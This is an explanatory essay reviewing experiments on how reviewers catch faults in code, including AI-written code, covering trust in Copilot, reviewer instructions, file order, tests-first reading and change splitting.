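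Catching more faults doesn't prove better judgement. Suppose a reviewer stops 10 of 20 faulty changes and holds up 5 of 80 sound ones. After a course full of alarming examples, she stops 14 faulty changes but holds up 20 sound ones. The gap between her approval rates for sound and faulty changes has grown only from 44 to 45 percentage points, so she has become more suspicious but barely better at telling the two apart. That suspicion may be useful in payment code, where a missed fault does far more harm than a delay. In other code, stopping four more faulty changes may not justify delaying 15 more sound ones.

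### A lecture and ten days with Copilot

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students, about half of whom had never used GitHub Copilot. The students completed a survey at the start and end of an 80-minute lecture. In between, the instructor explained how language models generate text, demonstrated Copilot's features and pointed out cases where it was wrong, and the students tried it on a small task. They then had ten days to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines using Copilot, and took the survey again.

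| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Before the lecture | After the lecture | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust Copilot overall | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| I understand Copilot well enough to know what it will do next time | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I believe its output even when unsure that it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |

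Shah and colleagues report that students' overall trust rose slightly on average, but the increase was not statistically significant. The clearest change was in how well students thought they understood Copilot, which rose by one point during the lecture. When the researchers asked directly whether trust had changed, 49.3% of students said after the lecture that it had risen and 16.9% that it had fallen. After the project, 39.4% said it had risen and 36.6% that it had fallen.

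Shah and colleagues did not measure how often Copilot was right or whether students could tell when it was wrong, so the study can't show whether any of these changes were warranted. A student whose trust rose may have been too sceptical before, or may now be too trusting. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that an instructor who introduces a tool in class seems to endorse it.

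The students' explanations are more encouraging. After the project, 36.6% wrote that Copilot needs a competent programmer, usually because they had to find, fix or write part of the code themselves. Of those whose trust had risen, 29% also wrote this. The students may have learned something about Copilot's limits that a single trust score doesn't capture. An instructor could check this by asking students to predict, before each task, whether Copilot will get it right. If the lecture taught them how Copilot behaves, their predictions should become more accurate as their confidence grows.

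### Telling reviewers what to look for

One sentence of instruction had a much larger effect on what reviewers found. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a 160-line change that let users register for a website. The change had two security faults. It wrote users' private data to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

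The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One received no special instructions. The other three were asked to look for security faults. Of these three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a checklist with only the seven items relevant to this change.

| What reviewers received | Found the logged data | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
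| No special instructions | 3% (1 of 33) | 21% (7 of 33) |
| Request to look for security faults | 46% (19 of 41) | 61% (25 of 41) |
| Request and general checklist | 46% (16 of 35) | 57% (20 of 35) |
| Request and tailored checklist | 46% (19 of 41) | 68% (28 of 41) |

Taking both faults together, reviewers found 12% of them without the instruction and 54% with the instruction alone, which is between four and five times as many. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times as likely to find a fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The effect is still very large for an instruction that takes almost no effort to give.

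The checklists added no significant benefit, although groups of about 40 may have been too small to reveal a modest one. Participants' explanations suggest why. Many who had no special instructions said they had focused on other things, such as the code's structure, and the request redirected their attention. Those who missed the weak algorithm despite the request mostly said they lacked the knowledge. A checklist can remind a reviewer to check how the code protects passwords, but if she believes MD5 is safe, she will still accept it. One participant with a checklist had judged MD5 a good choice.

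Asking participants to look for security faults may have made them more likely to miss other bugs or to object to code that was fine. The experiment couldn't show whether they missed other bugs, because the researchers had removed every other problem they knew of from the code. They also didn't report how often participants raised false alarms. A team that asks for a security review of everything might catch more security faults but fewer ordinary bugs, such as incorrect refunds.

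An earlier experiment shows how much a reviewer's accuracy depends on recognising the fault. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the change was open to SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. For the other 66, it let employees buy a negative number of holiday days, so that the company would pay them instead of charging them. Both faults come from failing to check what the user enters.

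In the first review, 52 of the 80 found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 found the negative number. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was or where, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and seven found the negative number, while 60 people still found nothing. The second look had no comparison group, so some of the 20 might have found the vulnerability without the warning, just by reading the code again.

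The warning also misled some people. The code contained an ordinary bug as well, and in eight of the explanations for missing the negative number, participants said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. Someone who knows there is one fault to find may stop at the first thing that looks wrong.

The shop's refund error resembles the negative number more than it resembles the SQL injection. In both cases the arithmetic is correct, no famous attack comes to mind, and the reviewer has to imagine a particular customer doing a particular thing. The instruction "work out what a customer gets back for one of three discounted items" would lead her to the $5 refund, while "look for security faults" probably would not. Braz and colleagues suggest teaching security through practical attack scenarios, which seem easier to remember than general advice. The shop could do the same with its own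 past errors, but it would have to test reviewers on different errors to learn whether they had done more than remember the examples.

### Reading tests first

A team can also change what a reviewer sees first without changing her instructions. Some developers recommend starting with the tests, because tests describe what the code is supposed to do. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) tested this advice with 92 developers, who each reviewed one or two changes to a small game. The researchers had planted bugs and maintainability problems, such as misleading names, in both the tests and the production code, which users run. Some participants saw the tests first, some the production code first, and some only the production code.

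| Average share found | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% | not shown |
| Maintainability problems in tests | 18% | 13% | not shown |

Starting with the tests more than doubled the share of test bugs found, but reviewers noticed fewer maintainability problems in the production code. Both differences were statistically significant, while those in production bugs found and reviewing time were not. Two outside experts who didn't know which order each reviewer had used rated the comments about equally good. Reading the tests first therefore seems to have shifted reviewers' attention toward the tests without increasing it overall.

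That trade may suit AI-written code better than it suited the code in the experiment, since the shop's refund error is easiest to see in the agent's test that expects $5. However, the bugs planted in the experiment were coding errors, such as copy-and-paste mistakes, that a reviewer can spot without knowing any business rules. A reviewer who reads the agent's test before working out the refund herself may also assume that $5 is the required amount.

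Few developers choose to review tests first. Of the 103 developers Spadini and colleagues surveyed, 18 always or almost always started with the tests, while 41 never or almost never did. Many considered tests less important than production code, and 15 said they followed the order in which their review tool showed the files.

### The order of files

That order is usually alphabetical. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, suspected that it affects what reviewers catch. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source projects, they found that files received fewer comments the later they appeared, even after allowing for the size of the changes and whether the file was a test. Later files might just have fewer problems, so they then ran an experiment.

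In one experiment, 106 people reviewed a change to five files of similar length. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One bug gave customers at a certain membership level no discount when they should have had 10%. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), and when its file came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). People also found the other bug, a missing command that made the program apply the wrong shipping cost, more often when its file came first (52% against 43%), but this smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

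Participants had the first file on screen for about eight and a half minutes on average and the last for about six. Yet roughly three quarters said a bug's position had not affected whether they found it, so asking reviewers what helps them is a poor way to choose a method.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects for lasting effects of file order. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed 30th. The difference is small, and the measure is loose if it flags more than half of all files. Alphabetical order also sorts files by folder, so later files may contain different kinds of code.

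The same study found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any one file received a comment by about 8.7%. The shop's developer changed two files, the refund function and its test, while the agent changed six. If the same pattern held for the shop, the odds of a comment on the refund function would be about 30% lower in the agent's version. A review tool could counter this with little extra work by putting the riskiest file first, if it can identify that file.

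### Splitting a large change

Teams often split large changes in the hope that reviewers will find more defects. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) gave 28 developers and students the same two changes to a game. One added a new behaviour for an enemy character and the other reorganised existing code. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request and half received them in two. The changes totalled about 100 lines and contained three planted defects.

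The 14 people with the combined pull request found 20 defects, and the 14 with separate ones found 17, out of a possible 42 in each group. Neither this difference nor the difference in reviewing time was significant. But those with the combined version reported six defects that didn't exist, while the others reported one. This was the study's only significant result on what reviewers reported. It is fragile because it rests on seven comments and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

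If this result holds, splitting changes would reduce false alarms, which most of these experiments did not measure. Reviewers would then delay good code less often, even if they missed just as many faults. The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that reviewers are more effective on smaller changes, because both groups had the same amount of code to read. Asking an agent to remove unnecessary code may improve defect detection more than asking it to deliver the same code in pieces.

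### Whether the methods carry over to AI-written code

The experiments on instructions, order and splitting all used code that people had written or deliberately broken. Some of their findings should also apply to AI-written code, since reviewers tire by the fifth file regardless of who wrote it, and agents' changes often span more files. Other findings depend on the kind of fault, because a general instruction or checklist doesn't supply the project context that reviewers often find missing from AI-written code. Participants also did only one or two reviews, so nobody knows whether asking reviewers to look for security faults would still work on their two hundredth pull request, after habituation has set in.

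*From Preventive to Reactive* shows that engineers can overlook security when nobody asks them to consider it. Of the 15 professional engineers interviewed about their security practices, 14 then did a programming task with an AI agent, such as letting users update their profiles. None mentioned security in the first prompt, although several had just described the relevant risks. Only two caught security problems that the task didn't mention. One saw that the agent's code accepted whatever user ID came with the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a type of attack he had not considered.

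Talking about security just before the task was evidently not enough. The request in *Less is More* may have worked because it was part of the task. The comparison is loose, since these engineers were producing code rather than reviewing a colleague's change, and one said he would not have accepted the same result in his job. The two who caught problems differed in experience. The researchers concluded that experience doesn't reliably predict performance, but two successes are too few to establish that.

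In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task and manipulated ChatGPT to offer insecure help. Across four conditions, they tested the effects of prompts about security, warnings that the AI's suggestions might be insecure, and official guidelines on storing passwords. *From Preventive to Reactive* reports that developers often trusted insecure suggestions, including MD5, and failed to verify them properly.

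That paper is inconsistent about what reduced the use of insecure code. In one place it credits the prompts and guidelines, and in another the prompts and warnings. Prompts have the better support because they appear in both accounts. A prompt would plausibly work better than a warning, because "store the passwords securely" gives the developer something to do, while "this code may be insecure" applies to almost anything an AI writes.

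In their lab study *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about instructions. Their 21 participants also worked on storing passwords with AI assistants. They tended to put convenience ahead of security, but explicit instructions could steer them towards secure results. As in the experiment with freelancers, participants were writing code, and a secure result could come from a better prompt to the AI as well as from closer checking of its answer.

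None of these studies trained people to review AI-written code and then measured whether they approved the right changes. A team or university could run such a trial without much difficulty by randomly assigning half of its reviewers to a course on the agent's known faults and the rest to an equally long course on something else. A few weeks later, each person would review ten faulty and ten sound changes that had not appeared in the course. If the course raised the share of faults caught from 50% to 65%, the trial would need about 170 judgements of faulty changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is 17 reviewers per group if their judgements are independent, and more if some people are consistently better than others. The reviews of sound changes would show whether people had learned to tell sound changes from faulty ones or only to reject more changes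 overall.

### Skills that developers may not acquire

Although training adds to reviewers' knowledge, working with AI may reduce it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment from Anthropic, developers who had AI help with a programming task scored 17 percentage points lower on a later quiz than those who had worked without it. The largest gap was in debugging, the part of the quiz closest to code review. Debugging requires developers to form their own expectation of what a program should do and notice when it does something else.

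Among developers who used AI, those who questioned it, for example by asking it to explain the code or the ideas behind it, generally scored higher than those who had it do the work. This is probably because they kept doing some of the reasoning. A developer who asks why a step is necessary has to compare the answer with her own understanding of the program, and finds out where she is wrong. Pasting in a working solution lets her avoid errors, but she also misses the practice of fixing them. However, developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

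The experiment also measured only what people learned, so it gives no reason to think that a developer with ten years of experience will lose the ability to find a rounding error after a few months with an agent. The risk is greater for junior developers, who may be reviewing agents' code before they have debugged much of their own. Shah and colleagues recommend that universities make sure students can still understand, debug and test large programs without AI. The quiz results support that advice more directly than Shah and colleagues' own survey does.

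Developers may get some practice from the reviews they do at work. In the holiday experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability in the first review, after adjusting for other kinds of experience. Practice may have improved them, or teams may give more reviews to people who are already good at it. A junior reviewer who only skims and approves gets little practice. She would learn more by asking the shop's agent why it moved the rounding step, predicting what that does to a $25 order, and running the code to check both the agent's answer and her prediction.
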